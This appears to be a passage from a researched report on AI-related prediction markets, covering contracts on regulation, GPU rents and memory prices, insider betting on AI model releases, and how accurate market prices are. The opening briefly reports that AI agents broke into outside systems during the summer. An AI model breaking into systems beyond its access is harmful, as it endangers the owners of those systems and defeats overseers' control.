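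The June prices don't show how traders reacted to the events most likely to change people's minds, because those events came later. Over the summer, AI agents broke into outside systems. AI laboratories then called for mandatory rules, which the president rejected.

A reader of any later price has to allow for the time left, as with the AGI contracts. If nothing had changed after 3 June, a price of 9% should have fallen to about 4% by the end of September:

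1 − 0.91^(92 ÷ 211) = 4%

A price still at 9% on 30 September would therefore mean that traders had more than doubled their estimate of the chance per month. An unchanged price could also result from two reactions that offset each other. The break-ins and the laboratories' appeals should have raised the price, and the president's refusal should have lowered it, since a law would then need either a change of mind or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. To separate the effects, a reader would need prices from just before and just after each event, and enough trading to rule out a single buyer as the cause of a change. A jump from 9% to 16% after a break-in would not be enough to show that traders had reacted to it, because Orrery recorded a fall at least as large on a day with almost no trading.

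### What a payout leaves out

Payouts don't depend on how strict a law is or whether anyone enforces it. Polymarket's moratorium contract pays once a qualifying bill is signed, even if a court immediately blocks the law. This makes the contract easier to settle, but it also means the contract would pay in full on a moratorium that never stopped any construction. Mondaq reports that developers have been suing over moratoria and that several jurisdictions have already rescinded or replaced theirs.

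New York's order covers only projects that need a discretionary permit from the state's environmental department, and it exempts applications that were complete by 14 July. It doesn't cover a 49-megawatt project, but the legislature's bill would. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order sets no end date. Data centres made up part of the roughly 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting to connect to the state's grid. Companies could move some of them to other states, so the order might have little effect on AI development even though it is a real constraint in New York.

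A contract on federal rules would have the same problem, because it would pay as much for a ban on a use that companies had already abandoned as for a limit on training that delayed every new model by a year. Its price alone isn't enough to estimate the effect on AI progress, which depends on how likely each kind of law is and how much it would slow development.

### Could conditional contracts measure the effect of a law?

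Conditional contracts could address the effect of a law more directly. An exchange could list two contracts on whether a leading laboratory will release a much more capable model by the end of 2027. The first would be void unless an AI safety law passes in 2026, and the second would be void if one does. If the first traded at 51 cents and the second at 75 cents, the 24-point gap would not necessarily be the law's effect on the chance of a release.

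That conclusion could be entirely wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident, and the law has no effect on releases at all:

| | Chance | A law passes | The model comes out, with or without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| No serious accident | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The law passes after an accident in 10% of all cases (0.20 × 0.50) and without one in 4% (0.80 × 0.05). Most laws therefore follow accidents, which make laboratories more cautious whether or not Congress acts. The chance of a release if a law passes is

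(0.10 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.80) ÷ 0.14 = 51%

and the same calculation without a law gives 75%. The whole gap comes from the accident. These prices would still be useful to an investor who only wants to know what to expect if a law passes, but a legislator deciding how to vote would learn nothing from them about what the law does.

Adding the accident to the conditions would help, but the exchange would then need four contracts, each with fewer traders, and other hidden causes could remain. Another approach is to watch prices when a government does something unexpected. In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given to an American firm. Astral Codex Ten reports that a market's estimate of the company's future stock market value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. It concludes that the designation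 had no effect.

Polymarket's prices suggest that the designation had a small effect. The implied chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and recovered only to 83%. It may have recovered because traders decided that the designation was harmless, or because they thought it was harmful but expected a court to overturn it.

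## What do contracts on chips say about limits to computing power?

AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Traders can bet on GPU rental prices and on events that might affect the supply, such as export bans. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to list a contract on a chip shortage itself, probably because there is no agreed test for one. Anyone who wants to estimate the chance of a shortage has to work it out from other prices.

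### How a shortage would slow AI down

A developer with half as many GPUs needs roughly twice as long to train the same model. A training run of 100 million GPU-hours takes 83 days on 50,000 GPUs and 167 days on 25,000. The developer could train a smaller model or move GPUs from serving customers to training, but customers would then face higher prices or tighter usage limits.

A working GPU needs a processor, fast memory, packaging (the factory step that joins the two) and electricity. The scarcest of these limits how many GPUs can run. If there are processors and packaging for 12 million GPUs, electricity for 10 million and memory for 9 million, only 9 million can run, and building more power stations won't help until memory output grows. A shortage of any of the four can push up GPU rental prices, so a contract on those prices doesn't show which one is scarce.

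### The contracts on rents and memory prices

One Kalshi contract let traders bet on whether the average cost of renting an H200, an Nvidia GPU, would be above $5 an hour in August 2026. Yes cost 30 cents on 6 August (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). Kalshi settles these contracts using figures from Ornn, which publishes GPU rental prices.

The next table also draws on Armani's *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (2026) and Struct's *Will the Silicon Data H100 Index (SDH100RT) hit $1.50*. It uses Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* for the two planned futures. The H100, H200 and B200 are Nvidia GPUs, listed here from oldest to newest.

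| Contract | Settles on | Start | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, rents of five GPUs | Ornn's index | By March 2026 | $4.4 million by 27 July |
| Polymarket, rents of three GPUs | Ornn's index for the year-end contracts | July 2026 for the year-end contracts | $285,000 by 27 July |
| Polymarket, H100 rent falls to $1.50 by 30 April | Silicon Data's H100 index | 2 February 2026 (first day that counts) | $120,000 |
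| Kalshi, memory prices | The price of memory | 1 August 2026 | $13,000 by 19 August |
| CME, H100 and B200 futures | Silicon Data's indexes | Planned for 5 October 2026, now 2027 at the earliest | None |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), GPU futures | Ornn's Compute Price Index | Awaiting approval | None |

Very little money supports these prices. In July people held about 517,000 open contracts on Kalshi, which could pay out $517,000 at most, enough to rent 115 B200s for a month at the mid-August rate of $6.17 an hour each. Traders who want to bet on memory mostly buy derivatives tied to memory and storage companies. In the week to 16 August, they traded $7.16 billion of these on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange.

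Thin trading also produces inconsistent prices. Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026* showed a 92% chance of a rent above $1.95 but only a 63% chance above $1.91. Any rent above $1.95 is also above $1.91, so some prices were probably left over from old trades. The contract for each threshold also settles as No if Ornn publishes no figure, which lowers the price of Yes.

The research firm Allium, which Roberts quotes, found that two days before a contract closed, its price typically implied a rent about 10% away from the final one. For a B200 at $6.17, that is an error of about 62 cents an hour. Since July, Kalshi has also combined its contracts into forward curves, which show the rent traders expect in later months. The curves suggested fairly steady rents for the coming year, but this is weak evidence because prices were typically off by about 10% even two days before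 closing.

Polymarket's year-end contracts give a fuller forecast because they divide the possible rents into brackets. On 17 August, with the B200 at $6.17, traders saw these chances for the end of 2026:

| B200 rent at the end of 2026 | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Below $3.50 | 5% |
| $3.50 to $5.99 | 60% |
| $6.00 or more | 35% |

So traders expected rents to slip but not collapse. A collapse would suggest that companies had built more capacity than anyone wanted to use, as happened with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

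### Why the futures are late

Prices of the planned CME futures would better indicate how severe a shortage might be. A Yes share on "above $6" pays $1 whether the rent ends at $6.01 or $9, while a futures contract gains value with every cent the rent rises. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and traders could buy contracts for months up to three years ahead. A company that rents 1,000 B200s could buy 1,000 contracts at $6 an hour. If the rent rose to $7, the company would pay $730,000 more for that month and gain $730,000 on the futures.

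The CFTC has twice delayed the launch. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) that on 4 November CME agreed to a further 60 days of review, on condition that no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. CME's chief executive had already objected to the long review because Kalshi offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi is also seeking money to build a platform for futures, according to CNA's *Kalshi in talks to raise funds at $65 billion valuation*.

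The CFTC's concerns apply equally to the event contracts already trading. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which companies agree most prices privately and large sellers may have a lot of power over prices. The head of the start-up Compute Desk warned the agency that indexes based on short-term rentals are likely to attract manipulation, because there are few trades and moving the price costs little.

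The companies behind the two main indexes also have interests of their own, though this doesn't show that either index is wrong. Ornn helps match GPU owners with start-ups that want to rent GPUs, so it earns money in the market it measures. Silicon Data doesn't arrange rentals, but CME Group (2026) describes it as backed by the trading firm DRW, which plans to trade the futures that settle on Silicon Data's figures.

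The rent for a single GPU model also depends on the type of rental an index measures. Kalshi's prices implied about $1.70 an hour for an H100 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract that same month. Kalshi's contract would be a poor hedge for a company paying the one-year rate.

### Why a high rent doesn't prove that chips are scarce

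Between March and mid-August 2026, the implied rent for an H100 on Kalshi rose from about $1.70 to $2.75, and rents for the H200 and B200 rose by nearly 80%. Either a drop in supply or a jump in demand could have caused these increases.

Suppose the number of GPU-hours that customers want each month, in millions, is 160 − 10P, where P is the hourly rent in dollars. Owners offer 60 + 10P, because higher rents persuade them to keep older GPUs running. The two are equal at a rent of $5, with 110 million hours rented. Now shift supply, demand or both:

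| What changes | Customers want | Owners offer | Rent | Hours rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 − 10P | 60 + 10P | $5 | 110 million |
| A factory fire cuts supply | 160 − 10P | 40 + 10P | $6 | 100 million |
| A popular new model raises demand | 180 − 10P | 60 + 10P | $6 | 120 million |
| Half of each | 170 − 10P | 50 + 10P | $6 | 110 million |

A contract on "rent above $5.50" would pay $1 in all of the last three cases. Only the hours rented show that AI companies got less computing power after the fire and more after the new model.

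Computing power can grow and still hold companies back if demand for it grows faster. After the new model comes out, customers would want 130 million hours at the old rent of $5, but owners would offer only 110 million.

Rental prices can also understate how scarce GPUs are, because an average of the prices paid leaves out companies that couldn't rent one at any listed price. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out, and that customers who had them wouldn't give them up even after prices rose. It attributed the shortage to a jump in demand, partly from AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI that had raised new money.

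Traders would need figures like these alongside the rents to tell the causes apart:

| Quantity | What it would suggest if rents were rising |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours rented | An increase points to demand, a decrease to supply |
| GPUs shipped each quarter | A decrease points to processors, memory or packaging |
| Finished processors waiting for memory | A growing stock points to memory |
| Delivered GPUs not yet switched on | A growing stock points to electricity or unfinished buildings |

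### What the supply figures showed in late 2026

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Prices would have to have more than doubled to explain the whole increase. If the average price per GPU had risen by 30%, the company would still have sold about 62% more GPUs (2.10 ÷ 1.30). The supply of new GPUs was therefore almost certainly growing, so strong demand explains the year's high rents better than a fall in supply does.

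Memory may still be limiting how fast that supply grows. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory deals. A company has little reason to commit so far ahead if it expects memory to be plentiful. SK Hynix, a leading maker of memory for AI chips, has forecast a shortage through 2030, although it benefits when worried customers sign contracts early. Prices on Kalshi's memory contracts might have been a useful check on that forecast, but $13,000 of trading is too little for them to count against it.

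Electricity limits are harder to judge from Nvidia's accounts, because the company records revenue when it sells a GPU, not when the customer switches it on. If power is now a tighter limit than chips, as some in the industry say, sales could keep rising for a while even as unused GPUs sit in warehouses. There is some evidence against a large idle stock. Nvidia says the biggest cloud companies got its newest systems, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. But this is the company's own figure, and it covers customers who had probably secured their power years earlier.

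### Exports, tariffs, Taiwan and Nvidia's shares

Other contracts concern events that could change the supply. Each leaves out a step between the event and the number of GPUs in use.

| Event | What it could mean for supply | What a payout would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The US licenses exports of an Nvidia GPU to China | Chinese companies can get more computing power | How many GPUs China buys, and whether other customers get fewer |
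| The US imposes a tariff on semiconductors | GPUs cost more in the United States | Which products are exempt, and whether companies build data centres abroad instead |
| China invades or blockades Taiwan | Deliveries of the most advanced chips could stop | How long the disruption lasts and which factories survive |
| Nvidia's revenue or market value passes a threshold | Sales may have grown | Whether price or quantity grew |
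| A US state halts data centre construction | New GPUs may have nowhere to go in that state | Whether builders move elsewhere |

An export licence permits a sale but doesn't guarantee one. Few H200s have gone to China, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre GPUs there. So a contract on licences could pay $1 even if the licences hardly change who has GPUs. Even large exports would mostly move computing power from one country to another, unless Nvidia could get more chips made.

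Taiwan matters because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In September 2025, traders put the chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of that year at 6%, and no invasion followed. With about three and a half months left, that was equivalent to about 19% over a full year (1 − 0.94^(12 ÷ 3.5)). A contract that requires an invasion would pay nothing if a blockade stopped chip exports without any troops landing. In either case, GPUs already installed elsewhere would keep working, so the first effect would be to halt the growth in computing power.

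Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after a disclosure about his personal conduct, and traders could have learned nothing about memory or power from a fall in the company's market value that day. Contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue come closer to measuring supply, but few people trade them. Armani found that by mid-August, trading in contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin and on the chip company Broadcom's AI revenue had totalled $124,000, compared with $230 million for contracts on company valuations.

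### From a contract price to the chance of a shortage

Kalshi's H200 contract shows how much a reader has to add. Say that computing power "falls short" in August if leading AI developers delay training or restrict their customers because they can't get enough GPUs. The calculation needs three figures, and the market supplies only the first:

| Input | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the average H200 rent is above $5 | 30% | Contract price on 6 August |
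| Chance that computing power falls short if it is | 60% | Assumed, not priced |
| Chance that computing power falls short if it isn't | 30% | Assumed, not priced |

Chance that computing power falls short = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 39%

The last input can't be zero, because GPUs can sell out while listed rents stay low, as they did early in the year.

With the contract still at 30 cents, assumptions of 40% and 10% give an answer of 19%, while 90% and 50% give 62%. Under the original assumptions, increasing the price to 40 cents would add only 3 points. Most of the 39% therefore comes from the reader's own beliefs about the GPU market.

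The calculation also relies on two assumptions not shown in the table. The first is that a price of 30 cents means a 30% chance, which ignores the spread, the fees and the possibility of a distorted index. The second is that the H200 rental market is a guide to all the computing power used for AI, although the largest developers get much of theirs from GPUs they own or from long private contracts.

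The 39% covers shortages from any cause. To find the chance that supply had fallen, the reader has to assume what share of shortages begin with a fall in supply. If the share is a quarter, the chance is about 10%, but the market hasn't priced that share either. An exchange could do so by listing a contract that pays only if rents rise and Nvidia ships fewer GPUs than in the previous quarter. To settle the contract, the exchange would need a reliable count of shipments, but Nvidia's results give revenue instead.

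## Do people with inside information move the prices?

Employees of an AI company can know a model's release date before the public does, and some of them appear to have bet on it. OpenAI has fired one employee over prediction-market trades, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer. It is less clear whether insiders move prices much, because they make more money if the price stays wrong until they have finished betting.

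### The cases so far

| Subject of the bets | Money involved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releasing a model by 13 December 2025 | Four accounts won over $13,000 | Suspicion |
| Launch of OpenAI's web browser in 2025 | 13 new wallets staked $309,486 | Suspicion |
| Google's Gemini 3 model | One account won over $150,000 | Suspicion |
| Undisclosed trades by an OpenAI employee | Undisclosed | Dismissal |
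| Google's most-searched people of 2025 | One account won about $1.2 million | Criminal charges, which the accused is contesting |

By early September 2026, no court had convicted anyone over these bets.

In early December 2025, four Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th (first row). The Information calculated the accounts' winnings from their public trades, which don't show who owns the accounts or what the owners knew.

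The public learned in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the executive Fidji Simo told staff that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI has not disclosed the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades include any of the suspicious bets in the table.

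The Google case is the only one in the table to reach a court. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he used an internal tool to see Google's search data before publication, and that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon between 15 October and 4 December 2025. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* adds that the CFTC has also sued him and that a judge released him on a $2.25 million bond.

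Press reports in December 2025 had already described an account that won more than $150,000 betting on Gemini 3 and then about $1.15 million on Google's search rankings. The second sum roughly matches the profit in the charges. But the prosecutors didn't mention Gemini in their statement, so the use of inside information in the earlier bets is only suspected.

Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the case. As Wired reported in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they make three main arguments:

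- A bet on search rankings is ordinary gambling and not a "swap", the kind of derivative that the commodities law covers.
- The United States has no authority over a foreigner who bets from Zurich on a platform closed to Americans.
- The search data had no commercial value to Google.

A ruling in another case gives some idea of how a court might respond. Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier, is accused of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 26 October a judge in the same court refused to dismiss his case. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that she accepted that commodities law covers the misuse of confidential information, but left for trial the question of whether his contracts were swaps.

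A contract is a swap only if it concerns an event with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence", according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). A major model release would probably meet this test more easily than a search ranking, since it can affect the developer's revenue and its rivals' share prices. A secret release date also has clearer commercial value to the company than a search ranking does.

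### How analysts flag a wallet

Trades on Polymarket's crypto platform are public, but the wallets, or blockchain accounts, don't carry their owners' names. The data company Unusual Whales searched these records for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. It considered each wallet's age, trading history and bet size, and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets. The events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

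Its most striking example is the launch of OpenAI's browser. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, Unusual Whales' chief executive, says this clustering reveals insiders.

The cluster is suspicious, but a fair test also requires knowing how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome in the same period. If 13 new wallets won and 40 lost, the winners would look more like lucky gamblers. One person may also own all 13 wallets, since anyone can open several, so the cluster doesn't necessarily mean that many people knew the secret.

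Traders can sometimes work out a launch date from public clues, such as journalists' reports or new text in an app's code. Unusual Whales points to a wallet whose owner made over $16,000 in November 2023 by betting that Sam Altman would return to OpenAI. The owner placed the bet two days after the board removed Altman, and never bet from that wallet again. But journalists were already reporting talks about his return, so the owner could have acted on those reports.

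Even a good test produces many false alarms when insiders are rare. Suppose 10,000 wallets bet on AI events and 100 belong to insiders. A test that catches 60% of the insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else gives these results:

| | Wallets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 258 |

Only 23% of the flagged wallets (60 of 258) belong to insiders. A flag is a reason to investigate, and many of the 77 flagged positions could be held by people without inside information.

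Such tests also fail to catch some insiders. The AlphaRaccoon account dated from May 2024, about 17 months before the trades in the charges, so a search for brand-new accounts would have missed it. Prosecutors had evidence that blockchain records alone can't provide. They say Spagnuolo placed bets shortly after opening Google's internal data and had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies.

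Analysts have applied similar methods on a larger scale outside AI. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had bet on unlikely outcomes. It classed 556, or 4.5%, as potential insiders, and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. These classifications are also based on betting behaviour and don't establish what the owners knew.

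### The case for letting insiders trade

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed trading openly. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him as saying that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Scott Alexander has similarly argued that insider trading makes prediction markets more accurate. If a market is meant to show the public what will happen, the people who know should trade first. An employee who knows that a model will launch tomorrow buys Yes at 40 cents, the price rises, and everyone else gets a better forecast without learning who the employee is.

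The argument is strongest when a company is hiding something the public has good reason to know, such as a serious safety failure. It is weaker for release dates, because if insiders bet 40 hours before a launch, readers learn the date at most 40 hours early and learn nothing about what the model can do.

Insiders also have reasons not to correct the price fully. Someone who expects Yes to pay $1 would ideally buy every share offered for less, but a large purchase attracts attention, and many insiders can't afford one. They may also prefer to buy slowly so that other people keep selling to them cheaply.

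The Google case suggests that valuable information can stay out of the price. The singer D4vd was the most-searched person of 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026), prosecutors say Polymarket gave him a "near-zero probability" of coming first when Spagnuolo bet on him. CBS News reports that Spagnuolo bet only hundreds of dollars on D4vd appearing among the most-searched people, so other traders would have learned little from the bet.

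Spagnuolo allegedly bet on other names as well, and changed his bets as Google's data changed. The Western Journal's *Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data To Make $1.2 Million*, a reprint of an Associated Press report, says he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar. So even with the data, he could bet on the wrong person while people were still searching. A profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million is the same return as buying winning shares at an average of 70 cents. Most of the money therefore can't have gone into successful long shots, and the larger bets may have moved prices more than the one on D4vd.

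### What insiders cost other traders

The first objection is that outsiders pay for the insiders' profits. A market maker is a trader who continually offers to buy and sell, and who earns money from the spread. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and 20 of every 100 traders know the outcome. The other 80 know nothing and are equally likely to buy Yes or sell it:

| Out of 100 traders | If the event will happen | If it won't |
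|---|---|---|
| Insiders who buy Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Others who buy Yes | 40 | 40 |
| All buyers | 60 | 40 |
| All sellers | 40 | 60 |

The market maker can't tell who is an insider, but knows that buyers are more common when the event will happen:

Chance of the event, given that a trader wants to buy = 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%

To break even, the market maker therefore has to sell Yes shares at 60 cents and, by the same reasoning, buy them at 40 cents. Before fees, an outsider loses 10 cents on average by trading at either price. If everyone trades one share, the 80 outsiders lose $8 in total and the 20 insiders gain $8, or 40 cents each.

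This reasoning comes from a model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, which also shows how insiders can move a price without anyone identifying them. If a trader buys at 60 cents, the market maker raises its estimate of the event's chance to 60% and its quotes to 50 and 69 cents. These adjustments add up over many orders. If the event will happen, a typical run of 100 orders has 60 buys and 40 sells, which brings the estimate above 99%. After a typical run of only five orders, with three buys and two sells, the estimate is 60%.

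Insider trading can therefore do its full harm in thin AI contracts while bringing little of its benefit. Ten insiders among 1,000 traders would widen the break-even quotes only to 49.5 and 50.5 cents. Ten among 50 would produce the quotes of 40 and 60 cents given above. If half of the 40 outsiders then decided the market was unfair and left, a third of the remaining traders would be insiders, and the quotes would widen to 33 and 67 cents.

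If the bid were 40 cents and the ask 60 cents, Polymarket would display the price of the last trade. A reader might therefore see 60% after a single purchase, even though there is an 80% chance that the buyer had no inside information.

A thin market limits what insiders can win, because they soon run out of people to trade with. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made about $3,000 each on average, a small reward for someone risking a job at OpenAI. But one such bet is enough to make outsiders wonder who is on the other side of their trades.

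### Damage to the employer and to the decision itself

The information usually belongs to the employer, and employees have promised to keep it secret. A bet can reveal it even if the employee tells nobody. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, warns that employees' bets on company events can signal nonpublic information. A rival that saw new wallets betting heavily on an OpenAI launch could bring its own announcement forward. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that in war, if speculators can spot and copy insiders' bets in real time, foreign intelligence agencies can too.

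If traders copy any large bet from a new wallet, someone with no information could open several wallets, buy Yes, and sell to those traders at a higher price.

The most serious objection is that a bet can affect the decision it is about. Yes shares in the Polymarket contract on OpenAI releasing Astra by 31 August traded at 13 cents in mid-August. Ignoring fees and the effect of the purchase on the price, $1,300 would have bought 10,000 shares and gained $8,700 if the model had come out in time. A manager with those shares would have had a reason to hurry the final safety checks. Most employees would find it easier to bet on No and cause a delay, for example by reporting a fault that needs another week of testing.

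Former congressman George Santos did something similar on Kalshi in February 2026, when he traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) says he placed large trades and then made public statements, some of them false or misleading, to move the price.

### The rules now in force

Kalshi's rules are stricter than federal law. They bar people from trading on an event if they have important nonpublic information about it, are in a position to get such information, or can influence the outcome. The notice on Santos also cites a ban on trading by employees of the contract's "Source Agency", the body whose data or statements decide the outcome. If OpenAI counts as the Source Agency for a contract that settles on its announcements, all its employees are barred from trading that contract, even those who have no inside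 information.

To enforce these rules, Kalshi asks traders to name their employer before they bet on sensitive markets, such as those on company performance. Mondaq's *The High Price Of Insider Information* reports that Kalshi usually checks the answer only after it flags an account, and that it made more than 20 referrals to federal regulators in the first quarter of 2026.

Polymarket has moved away from Coplan's earlier position. It rewrote its rules to make clear that users can't trade on contracts where they might hold confidential information. In April it said insider trading has "no place" on the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. Polymarket says it flagged the trader in the Google case and worked with the authorities.

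AI companies' own rules vary. OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets, but Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that the company doesn't ban bets made without inside knowledge. An OpenAI employee could therefore follow company policy and still break Kalshi's rules. Google told CBS News that using confidential information to bet is a serious breach of its policies. Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, and found few with explicit rules.

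The CFTC's main rule, Rule 180.1, is narrower than Kalshi's. The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that trading on secret information is illegal under the rule only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who secretly bets on their employer's launch date breaks that duty. A company that bet on its own launch would not be misusing anyone else's secret, but it could face a manipulation case if it changed the date to win. Kalshi's rules would bar the company's trade in either case.

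The CFTC asserted its authority over insider trading on prediction markets in a February 2026 advisory, which Littman, Molesworth and colleagues (2026) describe. Since the summer, the CFTC and Kalshi have acted in several cases, none of which involved AI:

- Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, made $107,539 on Kalshi by betting on words in the president's speeches. In a settlement with the CFTC he gave up the profit, paid a $65,000 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban.
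- Santos gave up $17,570 and paid a $17,500 penalty to settle with the CFTC. Kalshi banned him permanently on 28 August and imposed its own penalty of $71,356.
- In November Kalshi stopped all betting on the president's remarks after the CFTC ordered a pause, according to HeadTopics' *Kalshi Bans Trump Statement Bets After CFTC Enforcement Action*.

On 23 November the CFTC adopted permanent requirements for reporting data on certain event contracts, as CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts* reports. The agency has also sent a final rule on its oversight of prediction markets to the White House for review, according to *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026).

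### Which AI contracts can have insiders

Inside information exists only when somebody already knows or controls the outcome, which is common for events a few days away and rare for distant ones.

| Contract | Who could know early | What could still surprise them |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release this month | The developer's staff and outside testers | A late delay |
| A benchmark score | The developer and whoever runs the test | A dispute over which result counts |
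| The top model on Arena at the end of the month | Arena's staff and companies testing unreleased models | A rival's release or a late change in votes |
| GPU rents this week | The index publisher and large GPU owners | A change in rents before the contract closes |
| A federal AI law this year | Congressional leaders and the White House | A lost vote |
| OpenAI announcing AGI this year | A few executives | How the exchange interprets their words |
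| AGI existing by 2035 | Nobody | Almost everything |

Even on release dates, insiders may know only the current plan. In mid-September, OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it then shelved the model. Someone who had bet on an October release because of that plan would have lost.

Researchers at AI companies have seen unreleased models and may have better-informed opinions about AGI by 2035, but they disagree with one another and can't look up the answer as Spagnuolo allegedly did. If the price of a release contract jumps from 40 to 80 cents two days before a launch, a reader has good reason to suspect somebody knows the date. The same jump in a contract on AGI by 2035 would more likely come from a change of opinion or one large order.

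## How accurate are prediction markets, and does that accuracy carry over to AI questions?

Researchers have compared the prices of hundreds of thousands of settled contracts with the outcomes. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are informative, but cheap contracts tend to pay out less often than their prices imply. Most of the evidence comes from sport, cryptocurrency prices, finance and the weather, so it is a weaker guide to contracts on AI.

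### Why cheap contracts lose money

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. For each contract studied, it recorded the last price before closing and earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, going back up to ten days. Counting Yes and No separately gave 313,972 prices.

Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, in which buyers pay too much for unlikely outcomes and slightly too little for likely ones.

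Suppose someone buys 100 contracts on different events at 5 cents each, for $5. If five pay $1, the buyer breaks even. If only three pay, the buyer gets back $3 and loses 40%. In that case, the people on the other side, who paid 95 cents for each No share, or $95 in total, collect $97, a gain of about 2%.

After fees and the wait for the payout, that 2% gives traders little reason to correct the price.

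Estimates of how much 5-cent contracts are overpriced vary. Bürgi and colleagues' linear fit to their data implies that these contracts won about 3.4% of the time. jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, which uses a larger set of 72.1 million Kalshi trades, reports a win rate of 4.18%, a 16% loss for buyers. Counting trades gives more weight to heavily traded contracts, which may explain some of the difference.

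Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders slightly overstate small probabilities and disagree with each other, which together would be enough to produce the bias. The bias was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, so experienced traders may be starting to remove it. The data mostly cover the very short term. Only 15% of the contracts had a price from ten days before closing, and the data include no earlier prices.

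### Does the bias affect technology contracts?

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) comes closest to a result for AI. It analyses 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and reports results for a "Tech" category, which covers AI and other technology and accounts for only 1.1% of the money spent.

The next table shows the average return on contracts bought below 10 cents and held until they settled. An "event" here is a group of related contracts, such as those on every company in a ranking.

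| What counts equally in the average | All topics | Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −20.7% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −18.9% |
| Each event | +4.1% | – |

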